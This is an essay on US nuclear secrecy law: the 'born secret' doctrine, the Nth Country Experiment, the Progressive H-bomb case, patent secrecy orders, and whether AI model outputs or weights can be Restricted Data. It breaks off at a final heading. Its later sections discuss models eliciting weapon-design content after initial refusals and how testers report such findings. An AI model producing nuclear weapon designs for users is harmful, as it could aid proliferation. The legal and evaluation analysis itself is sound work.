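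The AEC revised Part 26 repeatedly and gave up on it in 1969. It went back to negotiating contracts that involved no money and bound companies to secrecy. Hewlett nevertheless concluded that the AEC had relied on the born-classified concept throughout its existence, whether the information came from a government laboratory or from "the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

### Offences and injunctions

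Without Part 26, outsiders need no permit to share their own nuclear ideas. The main limits on them are the Act's criminal offences, which depend heavily on what a person intends or has reason to expect.

Section 2274 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", to communicate, transmit or disclose it in two circumstances. A person who does so "with intent to injure the United States", or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, faces up to life in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. A person who only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

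Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime under section 2275 only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the maximum penalty is again life in prison. Having "reason to believe" the data will be used that way isn't enough, so a reader who comes across a bomb design and worries where it might end up hasn't committed this offence.

A separate provision, section 2277 of the U.S. Code, makes it an offence for current and former officials, contractors, licensees and their employees to knowingly give Restricted Data to someone they have reason to believe is not authorised to receive it. The prosecutor need not show any expected harm to the country, and the penalty is correspondingly light, a fine of up to $12,500.

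Suppose an engineer who never worked for the government figures out at home how part of a nuclear weapon works and sketches it. The government would call the sketch Restricted Data. Drawing it is not a crime. DOE's witnesses told the House committee in 1980 that no statute forbade merely possessing such data or required private researchers to submit their work for review before publishing it. Showing the sketch to a brother is probably not a crime either, unless the engineer has reason to think the brother will sell it abroad. Posting it online is much riskier, because a prosecutor could argue that anyone would expect a hostile government to find it.

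If the sketch amounts to a useful invention, the engineer must also either apply for a patent or report it to DOE. The Act requires this of anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, within six months according to the House committee. The patent office must show DOE any such application, so Congress settled long ago that the specialist agency would see nuclear inventions either way. DOE can then ask for a secrecy order on the application, and in 1980 it was sponsoring 76 such orders on privately owned inventions.

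The government can also try to stop a disclosure before it happens. Under section 2280, if DOE judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. DOE has to show the court that there is or will be a violation, but it doesn't need to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. DOE can't go to court without the Justice Department, which also decides whether to prosecute. The government used this power against a magazine in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979.

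### What DOE's rules add

DOE did not publish general rules on classifying Restricted Data until the late 1990s. The current rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides whether it is.

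Information that someone in the United States produces without a government contract requires a decision by a more senior official. The secretary or deputy secretary of energy must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and can't delegate the decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), an earlier version of the rule, also required DOE to publish a notice when it classified private information. A secretary first made such a determination in 2001, according to Quist.

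The rule on private information gives outsiders some protection, because a junior official can't declare their work secret. But it fits awkwardly with the Act, because if the information was secret from its creation, it is hard to see what the secretary is deciding. Another early DOE rule told officials not to classify information if they significantly doubted the need to, and Quist raised a similar objection, questioning whether the Act allows them that discretion. The conflict matters most to a private researcher waiting for DOE to decide. On a strict reading of the Act, the work is already Restricted Data, while the rule on private information suggests that its status is still open.

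The rules also let DOE classify new information in a subject it has already declassified, unless the information is widespread in the open literature. A company therefore can't safely assume that its results are unclassified just because DOE has declassified the general subject. This rule departs from what the AEC told Congress in 1956.

People with access to Restricted Data must also follow a no-comment policy. As the House committee described it, government weapons experts may not "publicly confirm or deny the accuracy" of an article on nuclear weapon design. The rule applies even when the article is already in print. Published accounts of weapons contain guesses and mistakes, and a reader without access to secrets can't easily tell which parts are right. An expert's comment could help a weapons programme identify the correct details and avoid wasting effort on the wrong ones. When the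 Department of Energy revised its rules in 2018, it added an explanation of how such comments could damage national security and required a review of new documents that draw on possibly classified material from the open literature.

The policy is hard to follow when the government goes to court. To get its injunction in 1979, the government had to persuade a judge that the magazine's article was dangerous, and the defence secretary swore that it was broadly correct. The House committee asked why the government had abandoned its policy and authenticated the work it was trying to suppress.

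### The constitutional dispute

Critics of the born-secret doctrine argue mainly that it violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. American courts are particularly hostile to prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wanted proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Byron White stressed that Congress had passed no "express and appropriately limited" law authorising such an order.

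The government replies that the Atomic Energy Act is such a law. It argues that courts should respect Congress's judgement because Congress made disclosure a crime, provided for injunctions and identified a subject in which mistakes could be catastrophic. It also argues that secrecy has to begin when information is created, because officials need time to assess a discovery before it becomes public. DOE told the committee in June 1980 that the concept was as vital "in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism" as it had been after the Second World War, and that a major overhaul of the Act's enforcement provisions could be counterproductive.

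The argument from timing is good for weapon designs, since nobody can take back a published design, but much weaker for the rest of the definition. The Act may be "express", but a category that covers all data on producing nuclear energy is hard to call "appropriately limited". Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the committee that the government should have to prove the harm in each case, and could not rely on the information being about a restricted subject. The requirement of intent or "reason to believe" narrows the offences, but it doesn't help people know in advance whether their work is Restricted Data. The Bar Association had raised that kind of problem in 1967 under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. In the 1979 case, a district judge rejected the complaint that the Act was vague or too broad, but the case ended before an appeals court could rule.

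Representative Paul McCloskey, a Republican and former prosecutor, thought the doctrine worked mainly by frightening people. At a hearing in March 1980, he asked DOE's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true" but denied that it was a deliberate policy. Mary Cheh, a law professor whom McCloskey quoted, wrote that Congress had to confront the uncertainty created by the "sweeping yet ambiguous" provisions. The committee reserved judgement because it had not yet received the court papers from the magazine case.

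McCloskey introduced a bill to exclude lawfully published data from the Act's definition of Restricted Data and to punish private citizens only if they intended harm. The Act today contains neither change. It also lacks the words "whatever the source or origin", which would have settled in 1947 whether the definition covers data from private sources.

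## How the born-secret doctrine has been applied to people without access to secrets

Congress never added those words, so the doctrine's reach over private people has depended on how officials responded when an outsider produced nuclear information. Officials usually asked the person to keep quiet, and the person usually agreed. In 1979 they took people who refused to court. By then the government had known for more than ten years how far capable outsiders could get with unclassified reading, because one of its own weapons laboratories had tested this.

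### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964, a few months before China's first nuclear test, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began testing whether another country (the "Nth" country) could design a bomb without access to secrets. It hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names them as D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden. They could use unclassified information and had basic computing and technical support. Their task was to design an explosive that would give a small nation significant influence in its foreign relations if it built a few.

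The work took about three person-years and ended in April 1967. The laboratory's weapons experts assessed the design and apparently judged it credible, although censors have removed much of their reasoning from the public record. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) summarised later interviews in which the participants said they had learned that their bomb would have matched the one dropped on Hiroshima. The experiment covered only design, and nobody built the device. A real country would also have had to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which is generally much harder.

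The physicists had started from unclassified publications, but what they produced was secret. Their December 1966 report has an unclassified title, but its contents are marked Secret Restricted Data. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, a shorter account edited by Frank (1967), was also marked Restricted Data. A videotape of the physicists' briefing was available only to "qualified viewers", according to a follow-up report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory. The physicists could therefore consult their own design only while the laboratory cleared them to do so. Selden, at least, had no trouble with this because he had by then spent almost half a year in the laboratory's fission weapon design group.

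DOE released part of the summary in 1995, after the National Security Archive requested it, but removed the bibliography of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. Anyone could obtain those publications, but DOE presumably thought that a list of the useful ones would save a weapons programme time. More than half a century after the experiment, a member of the public requested the physicists' own report. The NNSA replied that it had found the report but that a declassification review would take "quite a long time", according to correspondence published by MuckRock, a site for public-records requests.

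This is good evidence that people without access to secrets can rediscover them, but weak evidence about the law, because a government laboratory paid for the work and could have kept it secret under the ordinary rules.

### Two student papers

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who did not work for a weapons laboratory, wrote a paper outlining a fission bomb from publicly available material. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper and gave it an A, but that grade was not comparable to the test Livermore gave its physicists. Newspapers took up the story, and Phillips became known as the "A-Bomb Kid".

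There seems to be no good evidence that the government classified Phillips's paper, though many people who retell the story add that it did. In 1980 Representative McCloskey listed private citizens and government scientists who had sent out their writings in good faith, only for DOE to classify them, and Phillips isn't on the list. Another student, Dmitri Rotow of Harvard, is. According to an account printed by the House Committee on Government Operations, Rotow found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos in May 1978 and wrote a paper about it, which DOE then classified. People may have confused the two students.

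McCloskey's list doesn't settle the matter, since he may not have known of every case. On the government's reading of the Act, parts of Phillips's paper could have been Restricted Data as soon as they were typed, without any official decision that could later be found. People who retell the story wrongly assume that an official must have stamped the paper. In some versions the FBI took a copy, but even that wouldn't show that anyone had classified it.

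### The Progressive goes to court

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, assigned Howard Morland, a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He read published sources and questioned several government scientists. The government never argued in court that he had seen classified documents or stolen anything, although DOE officials apparently suspected that someone had leaked. Morland and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb protected nobody and kept citizens out of a debate that concerned them.

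On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the manuscript to DOE and asked it to check the technical details. DOE's general counsel called two days later to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States and help other nations. DOE offered to help rewrite the secret passages. On 7 March the lawyer for the magazine replied that the magazine would print the article unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

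The magazine had probably weakened its own position by asking for a technical check, because after that telephone call the editors could hardly say that nobody had warned them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that they had "reason to believe" that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, as the offence requires. Warren did not say how much this finding depended on the call.

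### The argument from combining public facts

Classification by compilation means treating a collection as secret even though its parts are public. The ordinary classification system, which is set by executive order, allows this for government information when the collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not. In Morland's case, the government wanted to apply the same idea to a journalist's research.

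The government claimed that some of the article appeared in no public source, including a correct description of the type of design used in American weapons. It also argued that it could censor facts from the public domain once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, if the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Finally, it argued that the information was "classified at birth", even if Morland had worked some of it out alone.

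The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the material, and that other countries either had it or could get it. It relied on a 1945 case in which an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man named Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. Heine had used magazines, catalogues, conversations and a visit to the World's Fair, all lawfully open to anyone willing to make the effort. The government cited more recent cases in which people had sued to obtain official records. One judge had written that a fact was not in the public domain just because an expert could piece it together.

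Warren sided with the government on the facts because he had found ideas in the article that he couldn't find in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb and was an important witness, swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the manuscript. An expert for the defence used Bethe's own 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb as a source. According to Quist, the AEC had persuaded *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from that article, and the magazine had destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

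Warren also thought the skill needed to write the article counted against the magazine. Morland had to know which facts mattered, ask the right questions and guess correctly. Warren compared him to G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life*. Taylor did not need classified information, but the answer was not obvious to everyone who bought *Life*.

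That reasonably explains why a compilation can be more dangerous than its parts, but it is much less useful as a rule, because all good technical writing selects and connects facts. Warren didn't say how much skill turns public information into a secret, so a writer working only from libraries can't tell in advance when their work would become secret.

### Harm and prior restraint

The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by letting it avoid "blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s, who overlooked what now seems an elementary step in the theory of chain reactions, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many talented people, as several witnesses had pointed out.

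He also saw a sign that the information was not so easy to get in the fact that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American explosion. This is weak evidence, because the industrial obstacles he had just described could equally well explain why so few countries had the bomb.

To justify an order against publication, Warren needed an exception to the rule against prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the location of its troops. Warren considered publishing the technical details of the hydrogen bomb comparable, because a nuclear war could now begin without warning. He thought the Pentagon Papers case was different because those documents were three to twenty years old and, in his view, threatened little more than embarrassment, and because the government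 could now rely on a specific statute. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The judge seems to have decided the matter by comparing two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

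This reasoning depends almost entirely on how bad the worst outcome would be and hardly at all on how likely it is, so the government would win nearly every case about hydrogen bombs. It also fits poorly with the Pentagon Papers test, which requires *direct* and *immediate* damage. A country that had the article would still have needed years of work, its own factories and a decision to use the weapon. Warren nevertheless found the test satisfied because the article might speed up such a country's programme.

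Judge Warren was plainly uncomfortable about being, as far as he knew, the first American judge to restrain a publication in this way. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered to appoint five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge. The magazine's lawyer said the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren issued a preliminary injunction the same day, 26 March.

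### How the case collapsed

*The Progressive* appealed and asked for a quick hearing. The appeals court refused, and so did the Supreme Court in July, on the ground that the magazine had lost any right to a quick hearing through its own delays.

Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer and amateur collector of nuclear weapons documents, thought DOE was treating Morland unfairly. On 27 August he sent an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers, arguing that DOE had let leading government scientists publish the same ideas for years. The letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. DOE tried to warn every recipient, and on 15 September the government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. DOE did not know that the *Madison Press Connection* had also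 received the letter, and that newspaper published it the next day.

On 17 September 1979, four days after the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit heard argument, the Justice Department abandoned its efforts to stop publication. The court's decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, dated 1 October, consists of the word "dismissed". *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

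In September 1980, Warren announced a settlement under which the government would not prosecute anyone. He refused to make the government pay the defence's legal bill of about $250,000 or to strike his own orders from the record. The settlement made about 95 percent of the secret court papers public. Most of the rest went into a new category of "sensitive data", which people could read but could not quote word for word for five years.

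DOE got courts to enforce the Act against both the article and the letter, as it told the House committee, but both appeared in print within months.

### What precedent it leaves

The *Progressive* decision binds no other court because it is one district judge's ruling on a preliminary injunction. The judge relied on written evidence and the government's likelihood of winning, without a trial. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but even another judge in the same district could reject it. The appeals court did not endorse any of it in its dismissal. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion "continues to provide precedent" for later classification decisions, which is correct only in the sense that lawyers can cite it.

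Those lawyers can cite it for three main points: publishing in a magazine counts as communicating or disclosing Restricted Data under the Act; the Act's definition was not too vague or broad *as applied to this article*; and an injunction would have been justified even without the Act, because of the harm Warren expected.

The opinion is less helpful to the government on the wider doctrine. Warren made his own finding of irreparable harm, so he did not hold that a court may stop publication merely because information fits the definition of Restricted Data. He also found that some of the article was new, so he never had to decide whether a compilation of entirely public facts can be Restricted Data. He did not discuss the born-secret idea by name, although the House committee thought he had arguably accepted it. Because nobody stood trial, no jury has considered whether a writer in Morland's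 position commits a crime.

### Companies that did as the AEC asked

The government has found companies easier to deal with than editors. Companies want contracts, permits and patents, and few see any benefit in a constitutional fight with an agency that can withhold them.

When American firms asked to work on gas centrifuges in 1960, the AEC felt it could not simply refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and a ban would have put the Americans at a disadvantage. From April 1961 the AEC required permits with secrecy conditions, even for firms that did not want access to its secrets. By 1964 its own contractors were far ahead, and its staff proposed closing the government's centrifuge data to private firms. Later in the decade the AEC asked four companies to stop their research altogether, and according to Quist, all four complied.

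The staff had also considered banning private individuals from sharing or receiving centrifuge data. They rejected this because it would have raised, "in the sharpest focus", the question of whether the government was taking property without due process or compensation. Asking the companies to stop avoided that question, because a company that agreed had no claim to bring to court.

The fusion case began in 1969, when KMS Industries of Michigan told the AEC about its plan to heat fuel pellets with lasers until the fuel fused. The company hoped to produce energy, but the physics overlapped with that of thermonuclear weapons. Keith Brueckner, a physicist with the company, applied for a patent on the pellets in July 1970. The government put a secrecy order on the application that October and lifted it in 1974. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that the AEC did not classify the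 crucial ideas in laser fusion until 1972. That is hard to reconcile with the born-secret doctrine, under which those ideas were secret from the start.

Once the application was no longer secret, the Patent Office refused it, saying the pellets might be an atomic weapon. DOE sided with Brueckner, arguing that an invention with peaceful uses could be patented for those uses, and an appeals court agreed in 1980. DOE, the specialist agency, was less restrictive than the Patent Office, probably because it understood which parts were dangerous.

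None of these firms is a perfect example of an outsider. AEC staff noted in 1963 that many people developing sensitive commercial devices had previously worked on the commission's classified projects. When such a person has a good idea at a private company, it is hard to tell whether they worked it out independently or remembered it from classified work.

### SILEX, and how often the government uses the power

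An Australian company developed SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a process for enriching uranium. On 26 June 2001, the US energy secretary determined that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. Quist counts this as the first decision under DOE's rule on private work. The government didn't need a prosecution or an injunction, and development continued under secrecy. The decision shows that the government hadn't given up its power under the doctrine after 1979, and that it applies the doctrine to enrichment technology as well as weapon designs.

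Lawsuits are the rarest use of the born-secret doctrine. Quist counts *Progressive* as the only litigation over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, though the order against *The Daily Californian* technically came from a second suit over the same information. Patent secrecy orders are far more common. From 1975 to 1979, DOE and its predecessor sponsored 197 new ones. DOE also renewed 1,117 orders in one year, 924 of them on inventions from its own programmes or its predecessors'. The renewed orders on private applications had been in force for an average of 11 years.

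Nobody knows how many outsiders have produced Restricted Data without the government noticing. DOE learned of Morland's article because the magazine sent it in, and the AEC learned of the fusion work because KMS consulted the agency. The government may not notice someone who publishes quietly or never publishes. DOE also sometimes chooses not to act on a disclosure it knows about. In October 1979 a reporter asked why DOE still classified two letters about the *Progressive* affair that national publications had printed in full. A DOE official replied that the department was "no longer taking action to control" them.

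## Whether an AI model's output or weights can be Restricted Data

The papers that DOE tried to control in those cases had human authors, who knew roughly what they had written. An AI model can produce pages about weapon design that no expert has read, for a user who may not understand them. The Atomic Energy Act has no provision on such output, and there seem to be no prosecutions or court rulings about it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how lawsuits could upset AI regulation, found only one case in which a court dealt directly with born-secret information, the dispute over *The Progressive*.

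The Department of Energy (DOE) doesn't seem to have published guidance for outside developers on when a model's output becomes Restricted Data. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) governs the department's own use of AI tools. DOE's classification rules in the Code of Federal Regulations include a section on who must review output from classified computer systems, but a public chatbot isn't a classified system.

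### The argument that the Act already covers AI

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Act may well apply to AI anyway. Both are at Princeton, where Zhang studies AI and law and Henderson teaches computer science and public affairs. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A model's output can contain Restricted Data even if the model put it together from public sources.
2. Producing that output for a user may count as communicating Restricted Data, which can be a crime.
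3. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI may have "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States.
4. If anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model with public weights, the weights themselves may be born secret.

If this is right, DOE has more power over AI developers than the voluntary testing agreements suggest. It could subpoena a developer for a model's output, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a release.

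### Output put together from public sources

The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on weapon design, with no exception for data that someone worked out in a library. That wording supports the argument that a model's output can be Restricted Data, but how strongly depends on what the model has produced.

A model that repeats a leaked document may well be producing Restricted Data, while one that repeats a report DOE has declassified isn't. The House Committee on Government Operations reviewed the court rulings and concluded that official publication will probably put information in the public domain, but a leak won't unless the information is already so widely known that secrecy is pointless. Developers train models on too much text to check every page for nuclear secrets, so a company could pass on leaked Restricted Data without knowing it had any.

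The law is less clear when a model combines public facts into something no public source contains. Zhang and Henderson rely on the *Progressive* case here and describe Morland's information as publicly available. That was the magazine's position, but the judge didn't accept it for the whole article, so the case doesn't settle the point. They also write that the government classified John Aristotle Phillips's student paper, but there seems to be no good evidence that it did. The Nth Country physicists are a better example, but they worked for the government.

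Models may also recover what officials have removed from a document. In its 2024 memorandum, the White House noted that AI systems had shown they could extract "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted data, and told DOE and other agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify. The agencies might have to reconsider documents like the summary of the Nth Country Experiment, which DOE released without its bibliography.

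### Output that may be wrong

A user without access to secrets can't tell a correct weapon design from a plausible one that wouldn't work. It isn't clear whether a wrong design is Restricted Data. The definition covers "all data concerning" weapon design, which is broad enough to include mistakes, but DOE has little reason to protect complete nonsense. Many wrong designs won't be nonsense, though. A design with one bad part could help a team that can spot the flaw, and even a total failure could save a weapons programme from trying the same thing.

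Only DOE can settle whether a design is Restricted Data, but its no-comment policy bars its experts from saying publicly whether a published design is correct. If DOE seized only the correct designs, anyone could use its reactions to check a model's answers. DOE therefore has good reason to treat correct and incorrect designs alike, at least in public.

DOE would also struggle with the quantity of AI output under its own procedure, because the energy secretary or the deputy must rule on private information. That was workable for one Australian enrichment process, but a model can write hundreds of different designs in an afternoon, so DOE would probably have to rule on whole subjects instead of individual answers.

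### Who communicates the data

The offence applies to "whoever" communicates, transmits or discloses Restricted Data to another person. A model isn't a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it, but the Act's definition of a person includes companies. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and sends the model's reply to a user is transmitting that reply in a fairly ordinary sense.

On the other hand, nobody at the company chose that reply or knew what was in it, whereas the editors of *The Progressive* had read Morland's article and decided to print it. Judge Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communication, but according to a legal study that the House committee quoted, the Act's legislative history doesn't address even that. The earlier reported cases under this part of the Act all involved espionage. A prosecutor would be asking a court to extend the law to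 chatbots, and the only decision that has applied it beyond espionage is Warren's, which is not binding.

The user's position is simpler and resembles that of an engineer who sketches a weapon at home. Only reading the output is unlikely to be a crime, but posting it online would be risky.

If a user downloads the weights and runs the model at home, the developer has supplied only the weights and plays no part in the conversation. Whether the developer has communicated Restricted Data then depends entirely on whether the weights contain any.

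### What a warning proves

Zhang and Henderson quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic recalled its earlier warning that advanced models could become dangerous within two or three years, in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company that had given such a warning would find it hard to deny that it had reason to expect harm.

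A company's warning that some future model might help somebody with one of several kinds of weapon is a weak basis for a criminal case. The Act requires reason to believe that "such data *will* be utilized" to injure the country or help a foreign one. The warning is much more general than an expectation that a particular user will misuse a particular answer. If courts did treat such warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would soon stop giving them, and perhaps stop testing for nuclear risks at all.

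Zhang and Henderson reply, in effect, that Warren required little proof on this point, because once he was satisfied that the article could do harm, he assumed the editors had reason to believe it would. This is a plausible reading, but DOE's general counsel had also telephoned the editors and told them so. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it kept running a model unchanged after DOE told it that the model was giving out Restricted Data. A private letter from DOE would probably matter far more in court than anything on the company's blog.

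Even with a good case, the government might not prosecute. Mark and Scher point out that a trial can force prosecutors to reveal more secrets to prove that someone disclosed the first ones. They give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing roughly 150 documents to an Israeli agent. The documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged Kadish with espionage instead of using the Atomic Energy Act. An injunction against a developer seems more likely than a criminal charge because it requires less proof.

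### Whether weights can be secret

Someone could get a bomb design from a model's weights only by running the model and asking the right questions, because the design can't be read directly from the file.

That doesn't necessarily put the file outside the Act. DOE distinguishes between information and the thing that carries it. An earlier version of its rules, *10 C.F.R. Part 1045*, defined a document to include "a product or substance which contains or reveals information", whatever its physical form. A file of weights could fit that description.

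The armed forces have had to deal with physical products that reveal secrets. In the 1960s Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were Confidential, apparently because laboratory analysis could have revealed how they responded to radar. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, and the furnace needed to destroy it would have become classified too, because some of the metal would have stuck to the walls. In 1950, by contrast, a Navy patent lawyer testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's paint for ships' hulls and defy them to copy it "within any reasonable time", although a patent application describing the paint would deserve a secrecy order. Both cases, recorded by the House committee, concern ordinary military secrets, but the same reasoning could apply to a model. Its weights are like the tiles if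 a few simple prompts bring out a correct design, and more like the paint if that takes a weapons physicist months of questioning.

This comparison works best for a model that has memorised a secret document. It is harder to apply to a model that can derive a design from general physics. The three Nth Country physicists could do that too, and nobody treated their ability as classified. If the ability to derive a design is enough to make weights secret, then a capable enough model would be secret no matter how carefully its developer removed nuclear texts from its training data.

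Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be born secret. This would be hard to apply because a model's knowledge of a subject is usually spread across a great many weights that are also used for other subjects. DOE therefore couldn't simply restrict the nuclear weights and leave the company with the rest.

The paper also distinguishes between open and closed models. It suggests that if a developer keeps the weights private and can prevent the model from giving out nuclear secrets, for instance with a classifier, the model itself might not be born secret, only its output. The distinction is sensible for deciding whether the developer has *communicated* anything, but it doesn't fit the definition of Restricted Data very well, because a secret document is still secret when it is in a safe. If weights can contain Restricted Data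 at all, a private copy behind a good classifier contains as much as a public one.

If an open-weight model's weights were Restricted Data, each download might be a new disclosure. Publication doesn't end secrecy under the Act, so thousands of people could have Restricted Data on their laptops, and the government could do little about the copies. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, noted in July 2026 that action taken after a model's release won't always succeed, particularly with open-source models. Weights are best checked before release, but the White House's voluntary review framework doesn't cover open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the government should include them, because a company's duty to reduce foreseeable risks shouldn't depend on its business decision to publish the weights.

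The 2024 memorandum is the clearest official sign that the government saw a link between the Act and AI models. At least once a year, DOE was to send the president a summary of its nuclear evaluations of AI models and recommend whether "corrective action" was needed, including to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. The first summary was due in July 2025. The wording could refer to a model's answers, its weights or the secret material that DOE used in its tests. DOE could only recommend action, and its assessments went to the president rather than the public, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever wanted a developer to change a model to prevent such disclosure. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

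### A tester without a clearance

Suppose a tester at a small evaluation company has no clearance and no government contract. The tester questions a commercial model and gets several pages that look like a weapon design. The pages may be a serious capability finding or rubbish.

Keeping the pages is probably lawful, because the Act doesn't punish possession alone. But the pages may already be in a chat history, a shared folder and an automatic backup. A careful tester would stop asking questions, put one copy on an encrypted offline drive, and delete the other copies where possible. This would make it less likely that anyone else gets the pages, and help show that the tester didn't intend or expect harm.

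Companies that hold DOE access permits have clearer instructions. Under 10 C.F.R. § 1016.19, a permit holder who isn't sure that new information falls outside the definition of Restricted Data must mark it "Confidential, Restricted Data" and ask a classification officer at DOE or the NNSA. DOE also gives permit holders a guide to the subjects it has declassified. The tester can also treat the pages as secret until DOE has looked at them, but has no approved safe to put them in.

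An initial report can give the model's name and version, the date, the general subject, roughly how many attempts it took to get the output, and whether the model refused at first. It should leave out the output itself and the exact prompts, because a well-chosen series of questions can show which facts matter.

Even a report about a problem can be classified. In April 1979 four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, asking Congress to investigate the government's own release of secrets in the *Progressive* case. The government classified their letter and declassified it only in March 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the case. Because the scientists worked at a government laboratory, officials had a stronger claim over their letter than they would over an outsider's. The tester still has good reason to keep the description short.

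The model's developer needs to know about the output, and probably already has the conversation in its logs. So the tester can give the developer the account name and the time of the conversation without sending the pages again.

The pages themselves should go to the NNSA, which can judge them. The tester should call first and ask how to hand them over, because an ordinary email would leave copies on several computers not approved for secrets. It would be very hard to argue that someone who reports a design to the government's nuclear weapons agency expects it to injure the United States. The NNSA may keep the pages and never tell the tester whether the design was right. The tester then can't say publicly how dangerous the model is, and may not know.

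CAISI, which many testers would think of first, has no nuclear team and may be unable to take the pages. Even if some of its staff have the right clearances, its ordinary email and computers can't lawfully hold Restricted Data. Its officials also face a stricter rule than the tester does, because they can commit an offence just by knowingly passing the pages to an unauthorised colleague. CAISI's safest course is to accept the short description, refuse the pages and give the tester the right phone number at the NNSA.

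Sending the pages to Britain's AI Security Institute would be even riskier, because the Act's offences cover helping "any foreign nation", with no exception for allies.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to create a process smaller developers can use. Private conversations with officials may be enough for a handful of large companies, but a small company may not know anyone to call. A detailed public threshold would reveal something about what is secret, so DOE would probably have to publish the procedure and keep the test questions classified. This tester could still answer most of their questions from the procedure alone.

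### Whether the Act overrides state AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden part of the bill anyway. Under the doctrine of field preemption, states can't regulate a subject that Congress has reserved entirely for the federal government. Zhang and Henderson note that the Act has no savings clause (a provision that preserves state law) and conclude that the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information.

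The Supreme Court's decisions on nuclear power make this less likely than it sounds. The Court has held that Congress reserved to the federal government the power to regulate nuclear safety, but it has read that reservation narrowly. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), it let California block new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although the state could not have regulated the plant's safety directly. SB 1047's liability for catastrophes looks quite similar to the damages in *Silkwood*. The Act's section on cooperation with the states also leaves them free to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards.

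A state law would be more vulnerable if it directly banned models from revealing nuclear weapon designs, which federal law already deals with, or if it required developers to send the actual output to state officials who lack clearances. California's current law, SB 53, requires only summaries of certain risk assessments, and a developer can write such a summary without including a weapon design. The argument applies only to nuclear information, so it wouldn't affect state rules on biological, chemical or cyber risks.

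### The First Amendment

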